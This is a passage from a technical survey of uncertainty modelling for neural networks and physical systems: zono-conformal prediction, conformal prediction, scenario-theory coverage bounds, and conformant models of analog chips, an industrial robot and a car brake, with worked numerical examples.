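The model represents leftover errors with a term, φ₃. In the printed formula, every weight contains the same φ₃, and the method treats it as a shared factor like φ₁ and φ₂. This assumes that all the leftover errors on a chip have the same size and sign. That is unlikely, because the 64 weight settings have different polynomials with different fitting errors, and the minor process parameters affect each setting differently.

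For a single neuron, the assumption is often harmless. Let the neuron's inputs be h₁, h₂, … and the error in each weight be at most r. If no input is negative, separate errors can change the weighted sum by at most r(h₁ + h₂ + …), which happens when all the errors equal r or all equal −r. A shared φ₃ produces the same range.

The problem appears when a later calculation compares two neurons. Suppose both receive a single input of 1, with weights p + φ₃ and q + φ₃. Their difference is p − q, because φ₃ cancels. On the real chip, one weight may be r too high and the other r too low, so the difference may be off by 2r. The computed set then misses outputs that the chip can produce. Negative inputs cause the same problem within a single neuron of the first layer.

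This could affect the proofs as well as the enclosed share of samples. Cancellation in the last layer does no harm if we bound each class score separately, but that layer's leftover errors drop out of the proof if we prove the classification from the difference between two scores. Errors from earlier layers can cancel in both cases.

A separate symbol for each weight would avoid this, but the small MNIST network alone has 2,060 weights. Adding an independent error to each neuron, as the mismatch method does, would take only 20 extra symbols for MNIST. If the size of each error is r times the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the neuron's inputs, these errors cover any combination of weight errors up to r.

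Independent errors would also make it easier to justify moving from one simulated neuron to a whole network. Lützow and colleagues prove in their work on composing models that connecting reachset-conformant models of subsystems gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. If each neuron's model can reproduce the real neuron's behavior, we can match the real network neuron by neuron. A shared φ₃ prevents this because the value that matches one neuron may not match another. Sharing φ₁ and φ₂ is not a problem because, in this model, the transistors on a chip do share them.

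### How many chips does 2σ cover?

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues interpret the 2σ results as meaning that about 95% of the circuits are usable and only about 5% may be faulty. The figure of 95% is the probability that one normally distributed parameter lies within 2σ of its mean. The proofs require both φ₁ and φ₂ to be in their domains. If the parameters are independent, the probability of this is

0.9545 × 0.9545 ≈ 0.911,

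or about 91%. Dependence can't reduce it below 90.9%, and it reaches 95% only if the two parameters always leave their domains together. With independent parameters, the domains would have to extend to about 2.24σ to cover 95% of chips. If φ₃ also has a 5% chance of leaving its range, independently of the others, 2σ covers only 87%.

Whether a covered chip is "usable" depends on the accuracy the application needs. If the model is right, at least 91% of chips classify 95 of the 100 Breast Cancer inputs correctly, which is close to the accuracy without variation. For the CNN, the guarantee is only 64 of 100, compared with 93 without variation. Most chips probably do better, because an input counts as verified only if every chip in the domain classifies it correctly. A chip outside the domain isn't necessarily faulty.

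Because only two parameters dominate, we could get a more precise answer by dividing the 3σ domain into a 10 × 10 grid and computing a separate enclosure for each cell. At 1.77 seconds per cell, this would take about three minutes for an MNIST image, compared with eight hours of simulation. We could then add up the probabilities of the cells where the classification is proved correct, much as Wicker and colleagues added up safe boxes of weights. The total would be a guaranteed minimum share of chips that classify the image correctly. The smaller cells would also tighten the enclosures, so we might be able to prove that some inputs still undecided at 3σ are safe.

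Any such percentage leaves out mismatch, which every real chip has in addition to its global shift. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues plan to add mismatch and noise to the model. Each weight would then need some symbols shared across the chip and some of its own.

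## A neural network whose weight uncertainty is fitted to data

The chip models take their uncertainty from simulations of one or two neurons. We can also fit the uncertainty of a whole network at once by comparing its predictions with the correct outputs. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) does this for trained networks that run as ordinary software. We know the weights of such a network exactly, but its predictions still have errors of varying size. The method treats some of the parameters as if they were uncertain and finds the smallest uncertainty that could account for every error in a set of calibration data. For each new input, it then returns a set of possible outputs instead of a single prediction.

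### Placing uncertain variables in a trained network

The method starts with a trained network f and keeps its trained weights. It then inserts uncertain variables u₁, u₂, … into the network, which leave the output unchanged when they are all zero. We can add such a variable to a weight, a bias or an output. The method then fits a size αⱼ to each variable uⱼ, which can take any value from −αⱼ to αⱼ.

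Take the network that returns its input, f(x) = x, and make its slope and its offset uncertain:

y = (1 + u₁)x + u₂.

If u₁ lies between −p and p and u₂ lies between −q and q, the possible outputs for a positive x extend px + q on either side of x. The offset contributes q for every such x, and the slope contributes px, which grows with x.

Uncertain weights in a larger network likewise give prediction sets that vary with the input, because each weight multiplies an activation. An uncertain bias in a hidden layer can also make the sets vary with the input, because a ReLU passes on a small shift only when its neuron is active.

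### Deriving the linear program

In a network with several layers, the output is a complicated function of the uncertain variables, so Lützow and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation. Let dⱼ(x) be the list of derivatives of the outputs with respect to uⱼ, calculated where all the uncertain variables are zero. The prediction set is then

Y(x) = { f(x) + u₁d₁(x) + u₂d₂(x) + … : −αⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ αⱼ }.

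This is a zonotope with centre f(x) and generators αⱼdⱼ(x).

Every calibration point has to lie in its own prediction set. We could write the value of uⱼ at a given point as αⱼ times a noise symbol, but both of those are unknown, and multiplying two unknowns makes the condition nonlinear. Using a single unknown βⱼ for the product avoids this. A data point (x, y) lies in its set if and only if there are numbers βⱼ such that

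y − f(x) = β₁d₁(x) + β₂d₂(x) + … and −αⱼ ≤ βⱼ ≤ αⱼ.

Both conditions are linear in α and β. All data points share the same sizes α, but each point has its own β.

The measure of a prediction set's size must also be linear in α. The sum of the half-widths of the surrounding box is linear, since it equals α₁ times the sum of the absolute values in d₁(x), plus the same for α₂, and so on. The volume of a zonotope is not linear, because it contains products of the αᵢ. The linear program minimises the sum of the half-widths, added up over a list of representative inputs, while keeping every calibration point in its prediction set.

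Suppose the calibration data for f(x) = x are (1, 1.2), (2, 1.75) and (3, 3.4). The errors are 0.2, −0.25 and 0.4. With a single output, a point lies in its set exactly when the half-width is at least the size of the error, so we need

p + q ≥ 0.2

2p + q ≥ 0.25

3p + q ≥ 0.4.

The total half-width over the three inputs is 6p + 3q. This equals 1.5(p + q) + 1.5(3p + q), so it must be at least 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Choosing p = q = 0.1 achieves this minimum, satisfies the middle condition, and gives half-widths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With an uncertain offset alone, the half-width would have to be 0.4 at all three inputs, for a total of 1.2. With an uncertain slope alone, p would have to be 0.2, which also gives a total of 1.2.

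The answer depends on the inputs at which we want the sets to be small. Here we used the calibration inputs as these representative inputs, but the coverage guarantees require representative inputs chosen independently of the calibration data. If the representative inputs average between 1 and 3, p = q = 0.1 is still optimal. If they average above 3, it is best to make only the offset uncertain, because slope uncertainty widens the sets more at large inputs. If they are all positive and average below 1, it is best to make only the slope uncertain. All three models contain the same data, but they give very different sets at x = 10, with half-widths of 1.1, 0.4 and 2, respectively.

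With several outputs, the half-widths of the surrounding box are a poor measure of a set's size. The line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has no area, while the square with corners at (±1, ±1) has an area of 4, but the same box surrounds both. After both are rotated by 45 degrees, the half-widths of their boxes add up to 1.41 for the segment and 2.83 for the square. Lützow and colleagues therefore add the half-widths of ten randomly rotated copies of each set to the objective, which stays linear. In their tests, adding the rotated copies reduced the volume of the prediction sets by up to a third. With 300 calibration points, solving the program took at most about 0.8 seconds.

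### The linearised model and the original network

The linearised model satisfies data-driven reachset conformance by construction, since its sets contain all the calibration data, but the original network with perturbed parameters may not. A simple example is a single neuron, ReLU(x + u), with u between −0.3 and 0.3. At x = 0.1 the neuron is on, so the linearised set runs from −0.2 to 0.4. This set contains a data point at −0.1, but no value of u makes the real neuron's output negative. At x = −0.1 the neuron is off and its derivative is zero, so the linearised set contains only 0, although the real neuron can reach 0.2.

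This does no harm if we use the linearised sets as the predictions. But if an engineer uses the fitted ranges in one of the verification methods from the earlier sections, even a sound enclosure could fail to contain some of the calibration data.

In their method for dynamical systems, Lützow and colleagues avoid this by adding an error term large enough to cancel the linearisation error. For example, let y = (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂), with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1. The linearised model, 1 + u₁ + u₂, can go as low as 0.8, but the original only goes down to 0.81 because it also contains the product u₁u₂. If we add an error e between −0.01 and 0.01 to the original, it can reach every value the linearised model can, because setting e = −u₁u₂ cancels the product. The correction makes the reachable sets somewhat larger. It also requires functions with continuous second derivatives, so the proof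 doesn't cover ReLU networks.

### Which parameters to make uncertain

A neural network has far more parameters than we would want to fit, because fitting too many takes longer and risks overfitting, which means matching quirks of the calibration data that won't appear in new data. A bad choice of parameters can also leave the linear program without a solution. If only the slope is uncertain in the example above and the data include (0, 0.1), no value of p is large enough, because changing the slope has no effect at x = 0.

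Lützow and colleagues recommend adding an uncertain offset to every output and choosing the remaining variables at random. The offsets guarantee a solution, since they can absorb any error. In the experiments, the randomly chosen variables came from the biases of the hidden layers. None of the weights that multiply activations were uncertain, although the method allows them to be.

Lützow and colleagues compared this strategy of offsets plus random biases with a purely random selection and with an algorithm that picks variables whose effects on the outputs differ as much as possible. The purely random selection gave the largest sets. The algorithm did slightly worse than offsets plus random biases, and it also weakens the coverage guarantee because it uses the calibration data to choose the variables. Making more biases uncertain gave smaller sets but increased the computation time. For their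 other experiments, they made 10% of the hidden biases uncertain.

This choice is practical but does little to explain the network's errors, since a randomly chosen bias is unlikely to be their cause. If we know that a particular parameter varies, such as the friction coefficient in a physical model, Lützow and colleagues advise making that parameter uncertain.

### Classification

When a classifier's scores lie in a set, the prediction includes every class that has the highest score somewhere in the set. The calibration condition requires this prediction to include the correct class.

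To write this as a linear condition, let c be the correct class of a calibration point. There must be numbers βⱼ between −αⱼ and αⱼ for which the score of class c is at least as high as every other score:

f_c(x) + (effect of β on score c) ≥ f_i(x) + (effect of β on score i), for every other class i.

Suppose a network scores two classes, and each score has an uncertain offset. The network gives a calibration point scores of 0.4 and 0.6, although the first class is correct. The offsets have to close this gap of 0.2, so their sizes must add up to at least 0.2. With sizes of 0.1 each, both scores can be 0.5, and the prediction includes both classes. A new input with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 still gets a single class, because the offsets can't close a gap of 0.8. An input with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both classes, because the gap is only 0.1.

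Calibration points that the network classifies correctly impose no condition, since β = 0 works for them. If the network classifies all calibration data correctly, the program sets every size to zero, and the predictor is the original network.

This condition is much weaker than the one for the analog chips, because the correct class has to win or tie for only one allowed parameter value instead of winning for all of them. A fitted classifier can therefore include the correct class in every prediction even when we cannot verify any input.

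### Interval predictor models

Zono-conformal prediction builds on interval predictor models, which return an interval for a single output. In the 2009 version by Campi, Calafiore and Garatti, as Lützow and colleagues describe it, the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions of x. A linear program finds the smallest set of weights whose predictions cover the data.

If the functions are x and a constant, the interval for a positive x is

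cx ± (rx + γ).

The sizes r and γ correspond to p and q above, but the program also chooses the central slope c. For the three data points, minimising the same total half-width gives c = 1.0125, r = 0.0875 and γ = 0.1. The total falls from 0.9 to 0.825 because a slightly higher centre balances the errors above and below it. Zono-conformal prediction can't move the centre, since it keeps the trained network as the centre of every set.

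Interval predictor models are hard to extend to neural networks. Even with one hidden layer, the conditions on the weights become non-convex, which makes the best solution hard to find. For larger networks, earlier methods added an interval of constant width to the output. Linearising the network keeps the optimisation a linear program while letting the output sets vary with the input, and zonotopes extend the method to several outputs.

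### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is even simpler. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, sets aside calibration data and scores each point by how badly the network predicted it, for example by the size of the error. It then chooses a threshold from the ranked scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every output whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

For the three data points, the scores are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. If we take the largest as the threshold, the prediction for any x is x ± 0.4. Suppose the new point is exchangeable with the calibration points, meaning that all orders of the four are equally likely. Then its score exceeds the other three with probability at most 1/4, so the interval contains the new output with an average probability of at least 75%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the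 network.

A constant interval is wider than necessary at x = 1, where the error was 0.2. It can also be too narrow for inputs with unusually large errors, because the 75% is an average over all inputs. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Berta and colleagues, 2025) describes the common remedy for a single output, which is to normalise the scores. Dividing each error by 1 + x gives scores of 0.1, 0.083 and 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1 and the half-widths are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same as in the zono-conformal solution.

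The normalised conformal predictor still guarantees 75% on average because it fits only one number. Fitting p and q separately lowers the scenario-theory guarantee to 50%, since two of the four points can determine the fit. But the normalised score requires knowing in advance that errors grow in proportion to 1 + x, or estimating this from additional data. Zono-conformal prediction finds the proportions and the overall size from the same data.

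The simplest conformal method becomes more conservative when there are multiple outputs. It calibrates an interval for each output separately, so to cover four outputs together with a probability of 90%, each interval must cover its own output with a probability of 97.5%. If the four errors always rise and fall together, this is far more conservative than necessary. Conformal prediction can also use other shapes. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) adds a box to a zonotope predicted by a neural network and fits only the size of the box.

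### Experiments on ten regression datasets

Lützow and colleagues compared the three approaches on two artificial and eight real regression datasets, training 30 networks for each. The interval predictor is a variant of their method that returns boxes, and the conformal predictor calibrates each output separately. They measured the average volume of the prediction sets and the share of test outputs inside them.

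Overall, the zono-conformal sets were the smallest, with similar coverage on the test data. Their advantage was largest when the outputs were correlated. One such task was predicting the next four hours of a home solar installation's output from the previous 48. Errors in neighbouring hours tend to be correlated, and a zonotope can represent this correlation, while a box includes every combination of errors within its hourly bounds.

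On SD-R1, one of the two artificial datasets, zonotopes brought little benefit, although the dataset's two errors are strongly related. The reason may be that the direction in which the errors line up changes with the input. The errors are x₁u₁ and x₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are almost equal, so they have the same sign when x₁ and x₂ do and opposite signs otherwise. In the other artificial dataset, SD-R2, the random errors are u₁ and 1.5u₂, which line up in the same direction for every input, and the zonotopes were much smaller than the boxes. A few randomly chosen biases may be able to reproduce a fixed direction but not one that changes with the input.

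The tests also covered four classification datasets, including handwritten digits and forest types. Zono-conformal prediction returned fewer classes per input, especially for the digits and forest types, but its coverage was slightly lower. In the two artificial datasets, the classes overlap, so the correct answer for some inputs is a set of several classes.

The conformal baseline is weak because it can only produce boxes of constant size. Lützow and colleagues left out the more flexible conformal methods because they need extra data or access to the training data. Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) later provided a tougher comparison in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*. They generalised the idea of fitting several sizes at once so that it applies to other shapes, with zono-conformal prediction as a special case. They used 2,000 calibration points to predict the position of a vehicle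 at an intersection.

For predictions three seconds ahead, fitting the shape and size of an ellipse on all the data gave an average area of 5.64. Conformal prediction gave 6.82 when half of the data was reserved for the threshold and 7.55 when a quarter was reserved. Every method met the 95% coverage target in each of 500 runs. These results support fitting everything on the same data, but the experiment didn't include zonotopes.

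The vehicle's errors also formed three separate clusters, which no single ellipse or zonotope can fit closely. A union of three ellipses reduced the area to 2.76. The advantage over split conformal prediction nearly disappeared here, because the split method with three ellipses had an area of 2.79. The split method also ran in under 10 milliseconds, compared with about half a minute or more. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses unions of zonotopes for the same purpose. At about 90% coverage, these unions were smaller than a competing type of union in four of five scenes of moving pedestrians and larger in the fifth.

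### One wild data point

A single bad measurement can ruin the fit, because the sets have to contain every calibration point. Suppose a sensor fault adds the point (3, 5.4) to the three data points above. Its error is 2.4, and covering it with the smallest total half-width over the inputs 1, 2 and 3 requires p = 0.8 and q = 0. That total rises from 0.9 to 4.8. Even at x = 1, where the data did not change, the half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

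Lützow and colleagues respond by removing a chosen number of outliers. Trying every combination would take too long, but only some points affect the total. In the original example, (2, 1.75) lies inside its set, so removing it leaves the total at 0.9. The other two points, (1, 1.2) and (3, 3.4), lie on the edges of their sets. Removing (1, 1.2) lowers the total to 0.8, and removing (3, 3.4) instead lowers it to 0.75.

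The default method finds these boundary points with another linear program, removes the one whose removal lowers the objective most, and repeats. This greedy search came close to the best possible result in the paper's tests. An exact alternative gives each data point a variable that is 1 if the point is kept and 0 if it isn't, then solves for these variables with mixed-integer programming. It took slightly longer than the greedy search.

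Removing the points with the largest errors is faster but leaves noticeably larger sets, because covering a moderate error can require much larger sets if it occurs where they would otherwise be small. If the first data point were (1, 1.3) instead of (1, 1.2), removing the point with the largest error, at x = 3, would leave a total of 0.9, while removing the point with the smaller error, at x = 1, would leave 0.8.

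Each removal lowers the coverage that the method can guarantee for new data. The following guarantees hold with 90% confidence over the random choice of calibration data:

| Dataset | Conformal, none removed | Zono-conformal, none removed | Conformal, five removed | Zono-conformal, five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 95.0% | 74.9% | 83.0% | 50.7% |
| Photovoltaic | 99.2% | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
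| RF1 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| SCM1D, SCM20D | 99.3% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% |
| The other five | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.5% |

The guarantees for Energy are low because it has few calibration points. Zono-conformal prediction has lower guarantees throughout because it fits more numbers. The interval predictors have the same guarantees as the zono-conformal ones, so using zonotopes instead of boxes with the same uncertain parameters does not lower the guarantees.

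On every dataset except RF1, the conformal predictor with five points removed has a higher guaranteed coverage than the zono-conformal predictor with none removed. Someone who needs a certain guaranteed coverage could therefore remove more than five points from the conformal predictor and shrink its sets further. The advantage of zonotopes in the experiments is clearest when coverage is measured on test data.

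The guarantee falls quickly partly because the method chooses which points to remove after seeing the data, so the bound has to allow for every choice it could have made. In their 2026 follow-up, Lützow and colleagues use a stricter rule that removes, at each stage, all the points that determine the current solution, plus others if necessary to make the number removed equal the number of fitted sizes. This rule can't remove just one faulty reading. The last row of the table is consistent with 15 fitted sizes and 1,000 calibration points. With those numbers, the stricter rule would remove 15 points and still guarantee about 96.3%, compared with 95.5% after removing five freely chosen points.

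Removing a point also gives up conformance with that measurement. If the reading came from a broken sensor, nothing is lost. If it shows rare but real behaviour of the system, the model's set excludes an output that we have already observed, and a safety proof based on the model could be wrong about it. The optimisation selects points by how much their removal shrinks the sets, which doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to check what caused each removed measurement.

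## What measurements of a robot and a car brake say about behaviour not yet measured

The guaranteed coverages in the previous section come from scenario theory, which relates the number of fitted sizes to the share of new data that a model will cover. The theory also applies to machines whose behaviour unfolds over time, with each run treated as one data point. In each run, an engineer starts the machine in some state, applies a series of inputs and records the outputs at every time step. The model covers a run only if it fits every reading.

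### Why few fitted sizes give high coverage

Suppose a convex program, such as the linear program from the previous section, chooses k sizes that keep the model's sets as small as possible while covering n measured runs. A support run is a run whose removal would change the optimal sizes. According to *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019), a convex program with k unknowns has at most k support runs. With one unknown size, for example, the run with the largest error alone determines it.

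Now add a new run and imagine fitting the sizes again to all n + 1 runs. If the original model missed the new run, the sizes have to change, so the new run is a support run of the larger problem. At most k of the n + 1 runs are support runs. If all the runs are independent draws from the same source, the new one is no more likely to be a support run than any other. The probability of a miss is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which gives

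expected coverage ≥ 1 − k/(n + 1).

For k = 3 and n = 1,000, this is 99.7%.

"Expected" refers to an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky data set can give a model with lower coverage. A second bound limits this risk. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − [the sum of C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k − 1],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The sum is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than k times in n attempts. For k = 3, n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, it is about 0.27%, so the coverage is at least 99% with a confidence of about 99.7%. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) explains that this bound is exact when there are always k support runs and conservative otherwise.

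With k = 1, the first bound is the familiar guarantee of split conformal prediction. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) explained this match in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. They recovered the conformal guarantee by treating the ranking of scores as a scenario program with one unknown, and they recovered known scenario bounds by choosing suitable scores.

Both bounds hold regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the accuracy of the model's equations. Inaccurate equations make the sets larger but don't change the guaranteed coverage.

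### What breaks the bounds

The runs have to be independent. Copying each of ten runs 100 times gives 1,000 runs but no more information than the original ten. A run with 100 readings also counts only once, because neighbouring readings are usually related.

New runs must also come from the same source as the old ones. A worn brake pad or a new controller changes the source, so the percentages no longer apply. Lützow and colleagues point out that if engineers choose demanding test runs, the bounds hold for new runs chosen in the same way, but not for everyday operation.

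Without convexity, a single unknown can have many support runs. Suppose three runs forbid θ from lying in [0, 1), [0.9, 2) and [1.9, 3) respectively, and we want the smallest allowed θ ≥ 0, which is 3. Removing the first run changes the answer to 0, removing the second changes it to 1, and removing the third changes it to 2, so all three are support runs even though k = 1. We could add any number of support runs by continuing the same pattern of overlapping ranges.

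A less obvious mistake is to fit the model's equations to the same runs used to fit the sizes. The number k then leaves out some of what the engineer fitted, and fitting equations is often a non-convex problem, so the equations have to come from physics or from separate data.

The theory also assumes that the program always has exactly one solution (*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, 2013) and that it is not degenerate, which means that the support runs alone give the same solution as all the runs (*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, 2019). These conditions rarely cause trouble. When several solutions are equally good, for instance, a tiny random change to the objective picks one.

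### Conformant circuits, robots and cars without coverage bounds

Engineers built conformant models of physical machines before they had these bounds. In *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits*, Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues (2020) automatically built the first conformant models of analog circuits. They approximated a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones, with linear equations that switch between several modes. They first enlarged the disturbances in the equations until the model enclosed simulations of a detailed transistor-level model. Then they enlarged the measurement error until the model also enclosed readings from the real circuit.

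The second stage is missing from the work on neural network chips in the earlier sections, which used simulations instead of measurements. However, the second stage involved only one circuit and six input signals, so we can't tell from it how much other copies of the circuit vary.

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, fitted conformant models of robots. Because their models were linear, the uncertainty around the predicted output was the same in every run, so they could subtract the prediction from each measurement and enclose the errors from all runs in one set per time step. They chose the robot's controller and the uncertainty sets together, because a model error matters only as far as it affects the controlled robot. According to their review, bounded-error identification had often found no parameters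 that fitted data from real robot arms, so researchers had to enlarge the assumed errors by hand.

Lützow and Althoff sort the task by how much the engineer knows. In white-box identification, the engineer knows the equations and needs to find only the uncertainty sets. In grey-box identification, some of the equations' parameters are also unknown. In black-box identification, the equations themselves come from data, through genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. A formula with small prediction errors can still have extremely large reachable sets, for example if it divides by a number that comes close to zero for some allowed input, so the last few rounds of the search favour formulas with small reachable sets.

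The white-box and grey-box models were fitted to 84 runs of an automated vehicle called EDGAR, each six time steps long, and checked on 304 runs of ten time steps. The white-box model enclosed 98.9% of the new measurements and the grey-box model 93.6%. Multiplying the uncertainty sets by 1.2 raised these figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and with a factor of 3 both models enclosed all the new measurements.

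These are percentages of measurements, not of the whole runs used in scenario theory. If the 1.1% of measurements outside the white-box sets all fell in different runs, about 33 of the 304 runs, or 11%, would contain a measurement outside the sets. Lützow and Althoff left guarantees for new data to future work. With 16 fitted sizes and 84 runs, the first bound above would have guaranteed an expected coverage of 81%, and only for runs of six steps.

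### ConfID: one program for three relations

Lützow and colleagues derived such bounds for ConfID, the method behind the pendulum results in the section on conformance. ConfID keeps the equations fixed and fits the sizes α of the uncertain quantities, such as starting errors, disturbances and sensor noise. Each measurement must have an explanation β, a list of values for these quantities that stays within the sizes α and reproduces the measurement. The three conformance relations differ only in which measurements must share an explanation.

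Reachset conformance allows each reading its own β, which includes a starting error and all disturbances up to that moment. Trace conformance requires one β for the whole run, and simulation conformance requires one for each step from a measured state. These two stricter relations have fewer unknowns and are therefore faster to fit. For a ten-step pendulum run, the reachset program has 185 unknowns, the trace program 32 and the simulation program 30. With 100 runs of 50 steps, the programs took 15, 1.4 and 0.45 seconds respectively.

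Lützow and colleagues prove that only the sizes α count towards k, not the explanatory values β. Each β appears only in the constraints of its own run, so we can replace those constraints with the condition that some suitable β exists, which is a convex condition on α alone. With 200 pendulum runs, the reachset program has 37,000 explanatory values, and counting them would make the coverage bounds useless. Instead, k is five for the pendulum under reachset and trace conformance, and three under simulation conformance, which has no uncertain starting state. With 500 runs, either number guarantees 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%.

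As in the previous section, the program can have no solution if the wrong quantities are treated as uncertain. For example, if the pendulum model leaves out the disturbance to the angle, the current state determines the next angle exactly. Simulation conformance then fails as soon as one measured angle differs from the prediction, whatever the sizes of the uncertainty sets.

### Tests on simulated systems

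To test the bounds, Lützow and colleagues fitted pendulum models to between 50 and 200 runs and checked each model on 1,000 new runs. The average coverage was always above the first bound. Five of the 2,400 fitted models fell below the second bound at 99% confidence, which allows up to 24. The bounds were conservative for reachset and trace conformance because the fits had only 2.2 to 2.7 support runs on average instead of five. After the fit, an engineer can use the observed number of support runs to get a tighter bound.

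Another experiment tested the correction for linearisation error from the previous section. It used a simulated drone whose model had slightly wrong mass and inertia. Under simulation conformance, the uncorrected model covered about 90% of runs when the disturbances were weak but only 70% when they were 16 times as strong. The corrected model covered about 96% of new runs. Its sets were 7% to 30% larger, with the largest increase for the strongest disturbances.

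Lützow and colleagues also compared ConfID with two alternatives that hold back some of the runs. The first fits the sizes to the remaining runs, then multiplies them all by one factor calibrated on the held-back runs by split conformal prediction. The second, the residual box, puts a box around the prediction errors and rescales it in the same way. They gave each method 200 runs and repeated the experiment 50 times.

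On the drone, ConfID's reachset-conformant models always covered at least 90% of new runs. Coverage fell below 90% in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions with the split method and in up to 16 with the residual box. The split method's sets were about as large as ConfID's, and the residual box's sets were about 30% larger per output dimension.

ConfID also had the better guarantee, with 86% confidence that coverage exceeds 90%, compared with 72% for the alternatives. But this advantage depends on how many runs the alternatives hold back. Lützow and colleagues chose the smallest number that gives the same expected coverage as ConfID, which is 12 for the drone and gives a confidence of 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. Holding back 19 runs would have raised the confidence to 86.5%, slightly above ConfID's, though probably with larger sets. The fairest test would compare set sizes at equal confidence.

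### An industrial robot

The robot data come from a benchmark for the KUKA KR300 R2500, an industrial arm with six joints. The model predicts the joint angles from the motor torques, using the arm's mechanics and a friction formula that Lützow and colleagues fitted to two trajectories. They smoothed the recorded signals and cut random half-second windows from the other 34 trajectories to use as individual runs.

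Making every quantity uncertain would have required at least 24 sizes, which is too many for 200 runs. The robot model instead uses seven, one for each joint's reading error and one for a disturbance that affects all joint angles and velocities in fixed proportions. This guarantees an expected coverage of 96.5%. ConfID's reachset-conformant models covered about 98% of new windows, compared with 97% for the split method and 96% for the residual box. These differences are no larger than the variation between repetitions.

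The new windows came from the same 34 trajectories as the old ones, so the guarantee applies to further windows from those recordings, but not to movements the robot never made in them. If the trajectories are a random sample of the robot's work, we could take one window from each and get a guarantee for new trajectories, but with 34 trajectories and seven sizes it would be only 80%.

The robot tests also showed a weakness in the correction for linearisation error. Friction reverses direction when a joint does, and the model approximates this jump with a very steep curve. Near zero velocity, the curve bends so sharply that the bound on the linearisation error can grow without limit over several steps. This happened with the simulation-conformant models, so Lützow and colleagues could report those models' coverage over whole windows only for the linearised version. An engineer would need a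 tighter error bound before using the original equations in a safety proof.

### A car brake on a test bench

The brake study by Lützow and colleagues follows a conformant model through the development of a product. A hydraulic unit receives a commanded pressure and builds it up in the brake caliper after a delay of about 0.14 seconds. The caliper presses the pads against the disk, which produces the torque

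torque = friction coefficient × piston area × effective disk radius × pressure.

Because friction varies with temperature, moisture and the history of the surfaces, the study includes eight braking tests, T1 to T8, under different conditions. In T6, the surfaces were wet while the brake was being run in. In T7, they were wet during the measured braking, and in T8, the disk had corroded for several days. Each test recorded 1.5 seconds of braking from 100 km/h at a commanded pressure of 54 bar.

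A single model without uncertainty couldn't describe all these conditions. When Lützow and colleagues fitted one model to T3 to T8 together, its mean squared pressure error was 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to each test separately. But separate models would be impractical, since the temperatures and surface conditions in the eight tests can combine in 96 ways. So they kept the joint model and made six of its terms uncertain. The resulting reachable sets enclosed T3 to T8, and also T1 and T2, which they had held back.

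This is weak evidence about new conditions. T1 and T2 were both dry tests at moderate temperatures, so they were probably among the easier ones to predict. A model that covers only half of all runs would still pass two random tests 25% of the time. With six sizes and six runs, the guaranteed expected coverage is 1 − 6/7, or 14%, and this guarantee doesn't strictly apply because the joint model's parameters came from the same six runs. Guaranteeing 95% expected coverage would require 119 runs and a separately fitted model. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are enough to demonstrate the method but not to give useful guarantees.

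The data also reveal little about what causes the uncertainty. Friction is a main source, but the program set the sizes of both friction terms to zero and assigned the variation to the pressure dynamics and to errors in the pressure and torque readings. At a constant pressure, a friction error looks nearly the same as a constant torque error. At a higher pressure, only the friction error's effect would grow, so the model could miss real torques. Tests at several pressures would distinguish the two errors.

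### After a design change

Late in development, engineers often change a component or its software. The brake study gives a rule for updating the uncertainty set W without repeating all the earlier work. The new set must cover the new runs and contain λW, the old set scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1.

If the system hasn't changed and there is just more data, λ = 1 keeps everything the old model covered. If the system has changed, a smaller λ lets the set shrink where the new system is less variable. Setting λ = 0 discards the old data completely.

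Lützow and colleagues tried this after doubling a gain in the pressure controller, which made the pressure build up faster. They recorded one new test, T9, and the old model failed to enclose it fully between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They then updated the model with λ = 0.99. The size of the uncertainty rose from 1.30 to 1.71 for the pressure dynamics and from 0.27 to 0.73 for the torque error, and the new sets enclosed all of T9. With this λ, a size could fall to half its original value only after 69 updates.

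The update required the model to enclose T9, so the fact that it does isn't evidence that it covers the next run of the modified brake. The older tests aren't evidence of this either, because they come from a different system. The statistical guarantee for the modified brake therefore has to be based only on new runs.

If no measurements are available after a change, the study recommends enlarging the uncertainty set by a margin based on engineering judgement and repeating the safety check. Lützow and colleagues state that this gives no statistical guarantee until new data arrive.

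### A hydraulic unit treated as a black box

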